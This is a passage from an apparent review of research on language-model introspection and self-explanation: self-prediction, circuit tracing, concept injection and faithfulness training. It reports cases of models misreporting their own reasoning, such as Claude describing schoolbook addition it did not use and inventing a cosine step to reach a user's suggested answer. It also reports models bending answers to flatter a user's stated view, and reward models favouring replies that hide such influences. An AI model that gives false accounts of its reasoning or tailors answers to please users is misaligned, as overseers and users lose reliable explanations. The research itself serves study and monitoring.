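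In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about .9 between the intended weights and the weights the models used, but only the largest learned to report its weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even correlated negatively with their choices, which nobody has explained. The largest model learned to report accurately only after it had learned to choose well. A copy saved partway through training already chose well (.82) but reported badly (.25). In a later copy, the figures were .92 and .83.

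A model can evidently act on a preference for a long time without being able to report it. This delay is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning wrote the preference and a description of it into the model together, since the two should then have appeared at about the same time. But the description could also be slower to learn, and Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports without the delay in the large model of a second family, Google's Gemma 4. They also compared the trained parts that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting, and found more overlap in models that reported accurately. This suggests that at least some of the accurate reports share a cause with the choices.

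### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's knowledge of itself goes beyond what anyone could learn from watching it. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama. If both models can draw only on those facts, Llama should predict its own behaviour no better than GPT-4o does.

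The questions were about properties of hypothetical answers. For example, the model had to give the second character of the answer it would produce if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount", without writing out that answer first. If it would answer "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". Training used 30,000 such examples, and the tests used kinds of questions left out of training.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples would probably not have made GPT-4o as accurate about Llama as Llama was, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

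In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

This is good evidence that the models used something other than the facts in their training. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate their answers, as with the question about Lincoln, and then read off the second character. That would also explain why the models could not beat a simple guess when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. A whole story is too much to simulate in one forward pass.

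They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, a question that matters more for explanations. Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, given the same examples, predicted Llama's reaction correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so one may predict the other badly because of its own tendencies, even if the other cannot introspect. The fairest test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model. The researchers therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training.

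Their topic was grammar, where a model's own leanings can be measured directly. A model that produces "the keys are here" more readily than "the keys is here" gives the first sentence a higher probability. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, the measure is

$$\Delta\mathrm{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and computed a second measure, $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A's replies draw on its own leanings, its $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$ should match its own $\Delta\mathrm{Direct}$ more closely than it matches model B's $\Delta\mathrm{Direct}$, even if the two models are very similar.

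The models judged grammar well by both measures, but on the 294 sentence pairs on which they disagreed, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded .25, even within a single model. More similar models predicted each other somewhat better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result.

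The comparison with near twins is weaker evidence than it seems. If twins have almost the same probabilities, a model that accurately reports its own will describe its twin's almost as well. The low correlation within each model is stronger evidence, since it suggests that replies about grammar draw largely on something other than the probabilities that govern the model's own writing. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that the case against introspection here rests on null results, but suggests that if that case is right, a model's explicit knowledge of grammar might be factual, like knowing a bread recipe, and separate from the implicit knowledge it uses to write.

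These findings are compatible with Binder's, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves. Without such training, Binder's models did about as badly as always guessing the most common answer. A user who asks an ordinary model about itself is in the situation that Song, Mahowald and Hu studied.

### The thermometer and the stricter test

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, don't require a model to have any advantage over outsiders to count as introspecting. On their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows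 them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. Their temperature caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party could using any process that takes the same amount of computation or less. Reports can meet this definition without being perfect. It makes privileged access a practical question of whether asking the model is worthwhile.

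They applied it to Comsa and Shanahan's example, reports of the sampling temperature. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The reports followed the style of the text, and the subject also affected them. Three of the four models answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

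Other models judged a model's temperature from its text as well as the model judged its own, but neither did better than chance, even when all the temperatures were clearly low or clearly high. This is a stronger negative result than a tie between accurate judges would be, because the self-reports were inaccurate.

Temperature is awkward to ask about because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so no activation records it. But a model has one clue that an outsider lacks. At a high temperature, the text will contain words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and its stored activations could reveal this. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" suggests that Claude can use such a clue at least sometimes, but the four models here apparently did not.

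The positive results may not pass the stricter test. Singh and colleagues note that an outsider can estimate Plunkett's weights by watching the model choose, which is how Plunkett and colleagues obtained the correct answers. They used 50 choices per character, while the reports took ten questions. Asking the model would pass the test only if ten reports were more accurate than an estimate from about ten choices, and Plunkett and colleagues did not make that comparison.

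Binder's result fares worse if the outsider may run the model. Giving Llama the original question costs no more than asking Llama to predict its answer, and shows the answer directly. Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical use for this reason. (Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as evidence of privileged access, so they may not mean to allow such an outsider.)

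### Knowing one's habits and observing one decision

Someone can know that they are impatient without noticing that impatience made them hang up on a caller this morning. Similarly, a model could have knowledge of its dispositions stored in its weights, like any other fact. But to know why it made a particular decision, which is what a rejected loan applicant asks, the model would need some trace of what happened on that occasion.

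The positive results in this section concern dispositions. Betley's models described general tendencies. Plunkett and colleagues asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", which sounds like a question about one decision, but they compared its reports with its average behaviour across choices it made in other sessions. They say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Binder's models made more specific predictions, about single answers, but did not predict what would cause those answers. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, similarly classes both Binder's and Plunkett's work as training models to report on their behaviour, which outsiders can observe, rather than on their internal states.

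The grammar experiments tested whether models can report stable leanings in their use of language, and the results were negative. Models also failed the temperature experiments, which came closest to testing whether a model can observe a particular event, because they asked about a sentence it had just written.

Knowledge of dispositions can still help to explain a single decision. Anyone who has Bourne's weights and the two vacuum systems can calculate that weak suction counted most in favour of A and the long hose counted against it. If Gemma could report that it tends to reject chatty applications, a rejected applicant who had written in that style would have a plausible explanation, and an auditor could check the claim by rerunning the model on other applications. The calculation works for Bourne because his choices follow a fixed rule with five known attributes. Gemma's decisions may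 depend on hundreds of features of the text, in combinations that no list of weights captures, and partly on chance. A true statement about its habits could therefore be the wrong explanation of that applicant's rejection.

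## Experiments that read or alter the network's internal state

When researchers train a preference into a model, they know the true explanation in advance. Nobody knows the true explanation for an ordinary answer, and the fullest record of how the model reached that answer is in its activations. Some researchers trace the computation behind an answer and compare it with the model's own explanation. Others alter the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

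### Tracing the route to an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their method, circuit tracing, works like this:

1. Build a readable stand-in. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. It has millions of units called features, but only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
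2. Trace one answer. For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{st}$, the contribution is $a_s w_{st}$. Dropping the small contributions leaves a diagram that a person can read.
3. Test the diagram on the original model. The researchers suppress a feature, or swap it for another, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

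The diagram would prove little without the last step, because the stand-in is an imitation and could reach the same answer by a different process.

In the best-known example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the word "Austin". The diagram also contained a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin. If the diagram is right, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

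If Claude explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would be largely right, but anyone who knows some geography would give the same one. A better test is a case where the model's method differs from the one a person would describe.

When Claude added 36 and 59, it used a different method from the one it later described. Researchers traced two routes running at once in its network. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which indicated that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

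The researchers attribute this to training. Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it had to find its own way to add in a single forward pass, and nothing in training connected the explanation to the method.

Claude's explanation would still score very well on simulatability, because the schoolbook method predicts its answer to every sum it gets right. Claude's mistakes could show that it actually uses a different method, but otherwise detecting the difference requires examining the network's internal state.

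Circuit tracing can also show whether reasoning that omits a hint is false or merely incomplete, which the hint experiments left open. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude can't work out that cosine in its head, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. According to the trace, Claude had started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. The written step was therefore a false account of the computation, since Claude had derived the cosine from the answer.

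These are selected cases, and the researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can't explain answers that depend mainly on where the model attends. One wrong explanation of how it did addition shows that Claude can misdescribe its own reasoning, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

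To find out how often, someone would have to compare many explanations with internal activity automatically. Bhan and colleagues set out to do this in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (2025). On two-step questions like the one about Dallas, a model's explanation names the middle step, in this case Texas. The researchers use a second procedure to put the model's activations into words, and check whether the same middle step appears there. (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a newer way of producing such translations.)

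A match is weaker evidence than a successful swap because activations represent many things that don't affect the answer. Gemma's activations probably represented the chatty tone of the loan application whether or not the tone affected its decision. Later versions of Bhan's work therefore also test whether the concepts in an explanation influence the model's prediction. The comparison still depends on the translation, and if the translation misses a concept, a true explanation that mentions that concept will look false.

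### Planting a thought

A researcher can also insert a concept into a model's activations and see whether the model reports it, a method Lindsey calls concept injection. Lindsey used it in the experiment where Claude accepted the word "bread" as its own, and in the main experiment, which involved asking the model directly about its internal state.

To get a pattern for a concept $c$, Lindsey recorded the activations $h_c$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about $c$", and subtracted the average $\bar h$ for other words. The injection adds this pattern to the activations $h$ at one layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

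$$v_c = h_c - \bar h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_c.$$

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on only some trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies, counting a reply as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could succeed by reading the concept in its own reply and inferring that it had been injected. In one failed trial, Claude first denied any injection, then said that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

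At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. That rate is low, but a model that guessed would almost never name the right word out of the thousands it could choose. None of Anthropic's public models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The other trials failed in several ways. The model usually did not notice a weak injection. A very strong one took over the reply, so that a model injected with "vegetables" began to talk about how healthy they were. At strengths in between, Claude sometimes denied the injection while showing its effect. With "ocean" injected, it said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

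Lindsey checked some simpler explanations. An injection might just make a model more inclined to say yes, but injecting the same patterns didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no. Claude might also say yes because that lets it talk about the concept, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let Claude name any concept if it detected nothing. Claude still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

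A model might also mistake an injected concept for part of the text. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name a word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, so they could tell the injected word from the sentence.

Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, which Claude's account of addition was not. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must have internally represented a fact about its own state before reporting it. A model would fail this last criterion if it said "I am thinking about love" only because the injection made "love" the most likely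 next word. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence that the model meets this criterion. To answer yes when asked about an unexpected thought, the model has to do more than output the injected concept, but nobody observed the internal representation that this seems to require.

Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and warns that the setting is unlike anything models meet in normal use. Even successful trials verify only the detection and the concept's name. Claude may have made up the rest, such as its remark that a thought felt like a gentle intrusion. The explanation in the prompt also affects the results. When Lindsey left it out and simply asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that Claude was aware of the concept.

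### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues re-examined these results, along with two other experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In one of those two, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads labeled sentences and has to predict the labels of new ones. The labels come from the model's own activations, so predicting them correctly looks like introspection. For example, each sentence might get a 1 or a 0 depending on how strongly it activates a certain direction in one layer.

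But the sentences described morally acceptable or unacceptable acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The labels largely followed that distinction, so a model could predict them by judging the acts. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before using them to pick a direction in the activations. The result was still a real direction in the activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything in the text. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For another version of the test, they trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before any layer of the network had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better.

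In the other experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked it to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured each of the two answers. Gemma 3 27B predicted the level for the true answer correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", without the false statement, was correct 57% of the time. Neither experiment therefore meets the condition of privileged access.

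Lindsey's experiment meets that condition, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. If every trial is either normal or tampered with, then "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials, and the model may be detecting only the oddness. They added trials in which they left the activations unaltered, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

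Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result. Llama did so well that, if the test measures introspection, it would be much better at it than Claude. But both models also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed, partly because they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", and neither was correct. A fairer version added the option that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama then performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

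This undermines the claim that these models recognise tampering as tampering. As Singh and colleagues say, it doesn't prove that the models are unaware of their internal states. A person can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio. The researchers also couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

If models detect only that something is odd, they should have trouble saying what it is. Singh and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found this in open models, which could detect an anomaly but not identify the injected concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also summarizes earlier work as showing that models detect an intervention far better than they identify it. Some of Lindsey's results are consistent with this. When Lindsey injected random patterns that stood for nothing, at a much greater strength,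 Claude still reported a thought on 9 of 100 trials. With these patterns, and with reversed concept patterns, it named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". In such cases a model may correctly detect a disturbance and then make up its content, much as Claude invented a reason for "bread".

Some results don't fit this account. Claude named the right concept in a fifth of Lindsey's trials, and the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested picked some concepts from a list of nine almost without error. The ability to identify a concept evidently depends on the model, the concept and how the question is asked. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, found that even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, named the injected concept 20% of the time under Lindsey's procedure, the same rate as Claude. When they asked it to choose the concept from a list instead,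 its accuracy fell sharply. Recognising a word should be easier than producing it, so this result makes the 20% harder to interpret.

### Replications that disagree

Results from other open models are also mixed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. The model is about fifty times the size of the one that Hahami and colleagues tested, so size alone doesn't produce the ability.

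Some of the disagreement may come from the size of the injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that concept patterns in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so multiplying a pattern by 2 makes a far larger injection at a late layer than at an early one. Weak injections go unnoticed and strong ones produce gibberish, so a replication can fail just because the researchers didn't find the right strength.

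*Introspection or entropy?* accepts that open models' reports can be accurate and grounded, but argues that they fail Lindsey's other two criteria. According to the paper, an injection spreads the model's predictions over more words (raising their entropy), which makes unusual answers such as "yes, I detect a thought" more likely, and the injected concept also appears in the text, where the model can read it. Lindsey's control questions count against this explanation for Claude, because injections did not make it answer yes to them more often. The explanation remains a good candidate for models that have not been tested with such questions.

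A model can also fail the test by denying what it has detected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in the layers of a Qwen model that said it had noticed nothing, though the signal weakened in the last few layers. Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better when trained not to refuse requests, although several of those versions also raised false alarms. Developers often train models to deny having mental states, and such a model might answer no regardless of its activations.

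In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and looked at both problems, the trained denials and the explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looked like introspection, which weakens the case for it. The most promising models, such as Claude, are closed to outside researchers, so Shiller argues that the companies that own them now have to show that their models are different.

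This seems a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, though it depends on Shiller's assumption that we shouldn't expect introspection to arise from current training. Someone who thinks introspection is likely for other reasons would conclude that the same results favor neither side.

### How the signal reaches the report

A yes-or-no question is a poor test, because anything that makes "yes" more likely looks like detection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked about location instead. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the location from text it had already written. A general push towards "yes" would not help the model identify word 6 rather than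 word 7.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. Each attention module consists of many heads, which look up earlier text independently of one another. The researchers took the outputs of certain heads from one run and inserted them into another, the same kind of test as swapping Texas for California.

They found two groups of heads. What they call gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two router heads in a later layer help to determine which word it names. To separate the two roles, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. They put both into a run with no injection. These are the averages over six ways of labelling the words:

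| Model | Names the right word | Correctly says "none" | Mixed run: names the router heads' word | Mixed run: names the gate heads' word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 38% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 38% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 40% | 5% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. When the models named a word in the mixed runs, their answer mostly followed the router heads. But when the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs during a real injection, the models often answered "none", even when the router heads' outputs contained the location.

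The gate heads help explain why models detect some concepts more readily than others. A head's response to an injection depends on how much the injection changes the keys and how well that change aligns with the head's query. For the concepts the models located best, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for a sample of the other concepts, but the query responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. Injecting a random pattern of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance.

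Zou and colleagues use this to answer Singh and colleagues. They argue that detecting an oddity is itself introspection by Lindsey's criteria if the oddity is internal, the report's dependence on it doesn't run through text, and the model isn't merely outputting the concept. This disagreement is mostly about terminology. But the experiment also shows that specific information about an internal change reaches these models' answers by a route that researchers can find and block. It doesn't test whether the same heads also respond to a misleading prompt, as Singh's objection would suggest they do.

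The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that it located most accurately. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection.

### From noticing a thought to giving a reason

To explain why it made a decision, a model would need to know how the decision depended on each concept represented in its activations. Gemma's activations must have represented the applicant's income and credit score as well as the holiday, and probably the tone. Even a perfect list of these would not tell the applicant which of them led to the rejection. A model that could reliably report any concept in its activations could still provide evidence that no outside reader of the conversation has, and an auditor might learn a lot by asking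 it what it had noticed about an input.

Injected concepts are also easier to notice than most reasons. They are strong, they don't belong in the context, and the model is usually told to look for them. Claude's method of adding two numbers has none of these features, because Claude always adds that way. If models can report only unusual internal events, they will be least able to report the routine processes behind most of their answers. The existing evidence fits this, but it comes from different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its addition, while the best results on injected concepts came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

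Atkinson and colleagues came closest to testing reasons when they compared the parts of their Qwen3 models used for choosing with the parts used for reporting. In each of 32 pairs, both models had learned the same character's preferences from the same data and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. For every model, the researchers estimated how much each trained component mattered to its choices and to its reports, then calculated how similar the two sets of scores were. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

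Where a model stores its preferences seems to affect how accurately it reports them. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in all the models. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the models that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in the others. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that produce verbal reports cannot access a preference stored so late. They tested this on a smaller, 40-layer model that had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

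This is better evidence about reasons than the injection experiments provide, because the report and the choice appear to draw on the same stored preference. But it concerns the models' habits and doesn't show that a model can tell which of many facts decided a particular case.

Circuit tracing can test a particular case without relying on the model's explanation. A researcher could suppress Gemma's features for a chatty tone and see whether the rejection becomes an approval. If it does, the tone mattered, even if Gemma's explanation mentions only the holiday. The researcher would need the model's weights and a trained stand-in for the model, neither of which a rejected applicant is likely to have.

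## Experiments that train models to explain themselves

Developers already train models on their explanations, but mostly to make those explanations appeal to readers. In a common procedure, a separate reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model receives only the text, so it can't tell whether an explanation is true. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) argue that this teaches a model to write reasoning that merely appears to follow people's wishes. They propose also giving the reward model information about which parts of the input the answer depended on.

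Preference training may discourage models from disclosing what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected pairs of replies from a hint experiment. Both replies in a pair gave the same answer to the same question, but only one admitted that the hint had influenced it. GPT-4o, standing in for developers' private reward models, scored the reply without the admission higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. This is understandable, since citing a professor's opinion supports an answer less well than working through the chemistry.

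Training therefore has to reward faithfulness separately, which requires a way to measure it. Plunkett and colleagues could train models on correct reports because they had installed the models' preferences themselves. For ordinary behaviour, *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes turning the existing tests of faithfulness into training objectives. A model trained this way could learn to pass the tests without getting better at explaining itself.

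### Learning from measurements inside the network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability tools to write the answer key. They trained models on three tasks:

- Describing a feature. The researchers insert a direction from the network's activations into the prompt, where a word would normally go, and the model says what kind of text activates it. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" do, a good description is "city names".
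- Predicting the effect of a swap. The prompt might be "Paris is the capital of". The model says whether its answer would change, and to what, if some activations came from "Rome is the capital of" instead.
- Predicting the effect of a deletion. The model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B" and says whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

For each question $q$ about a model $M$, a tool $T$ finds the answer by examining $M$ or rerunning it. Training then makes that answer more probable for the explainer $E$ by reducing the loss

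$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_E\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\big].$$

A question adds about 0.1 to the average if the explainer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

The explainer starts as a copy of $M$, and only the explainer changes during training. The result is a modified copy that describes the frozen original, which Li and colleagues concede is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. To find out whether a copy has an advantage, they trained other models on the same answers. These are the scores for describing Llama 3.1 8B:

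| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

For new features, a judge model scored how closely the descriptions matched the existing labels. The other column measures how well the descriptions predicted where in a text the activation would be strong. Training used only isolated features, so the whole activations test whether the skill carries over to a harder kind of input. The skill did carry over, though by this measure the trained Llama was only modestly better than the untrained one.

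Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and the two have nearly identical activations, so an explainer evidently needs activations in a similar format but doesn't need to be the same model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 12.6 on whole activations when it had to learn the other model's format from scratch, but 33.8 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two formats. Success seems to depend less on self-knowledge than on familiarity with an activation format that closely related models share.

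That fluency still reduces the number of labels a model needs. Trained on 0.8% of the labelled features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Labels are expensive to produce, so a model that needs few of them is useful even if a related model would do equally well.

On the other two tasks, Qwen3 8B was trained to predict how swaps and deleted hints would affect its own answers. It predicted the effects of swaps exactly in 64.0% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same answers, predicted the effects on Qwen exactly in 54.1%. For deleted hints, Qwen was right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right in only 5.0% of cases for swaps and 8.9% for deleted hints. Llama also predicted itself better than Qwen predicted it, by about 7 percentage points on each task.

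It is less clear that Qwen was reading its internal state. When trained to predict swaps without being shown the swapped-in activation, Qwen still got 59.9% right, more than Llama did with the activation. Qwen may have inferred much of the answer from what it would say to each prompt, as Binder's models seem to have done.

The original labels used to judge the explainer also contain mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions to which the judge had given the lowest score and blamed the explainer alone for only about 27 of them. Poor original labels accounted for over 40. One label said a feature responded to computational terms, but it actually responded to phrases like "rather than", which the explainer had correctly described as comparisons or contrasts. So a trained model can overcome some errors in its labels, but if the tool that produces the labels consistently makes the same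 kind of error, the model will learn that error too.

None of this training involved asking a model why it gave an answer. The deletion task comes closest, but it covers only one form of hint for each model, and whoever asks the question has to name the influence. A rejected loan applicant wouldn't know to ask what the model would have decided without the chatty tone.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

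Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, left it to the model to bring up the influence. They turned simulatability into a reward and trained in rounds:

1. The model answers a question with a hint, writing a chain of thought, and also answers the same question without the hint.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the first chain of thought and answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
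3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought to be open about the hint. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful chains of thought more probable and the failed ones less probable.

Nothing here discourages the model from following hints. It earns the reward by making clear whether the hint mattered.

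In one question, a woman said she had eaten the last donut although her husband had told her he was saving it. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her and called the offence minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "Yes", but would adjust its response to her perspective. It then answered "No". When the prompt leaves out her opinion, the model answers "Yes".

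Hase and Potts scored the results with a measure that counts both missed influences and false alarms:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}.$$

A simulator that detects 80% of influenced answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others scores $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.95}$, or 87%. Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B in its prompt, without training, raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

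The gains carried over to six hints not included in training, and a smaller GPT-OSS model trained on MMLU gained 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions. But the gains didn't carry over to hints *against* an option, such as a hidden comment that marks it as incorrect. Even when Qwen3-235B was trained on such hints, its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option.

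The researchers also tried more ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". Separate training on these raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, and its explanations helped no more than before. Training on hints didn't improve explanations for these ordinary changes.

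The models seem to have learned to look for a sentence that recommends an answer and to say whether they followed it. This is useful for monitoring a model for flattery or cheating, but it is much narrower than explaining oneself. In another experiment, which fits this interpretation, the researchers put the hint only in the second version of the question. The model therefore had to say in advance how a hint would affect it, and could only guess which of the hints from training to discuss. Hase and Potts conclude that the method works less well when a model can't tell which influences it needs to explain, as is usual outside experiments.

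The reward also gives the model an unwanted incentive to follow more hints and disclose that it did. The training gives extra weight to chains of thought that correct a wrong guess by the simulator, and such corrections are mostly possible when a hint has changed the answer. The researchers found that too large a weight can increase hint-following, so they chose one that kept the rate roughly constant.

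### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

In the donut example, the admission comes before the answer, so it may have helped cause it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on explanations given after the answer. They inserted either a single word or somebody's opinion into a question. In one example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might say that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but with the word "secretly" inserted before "stayed late", it might say that Jordan wanted to take credit.

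Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

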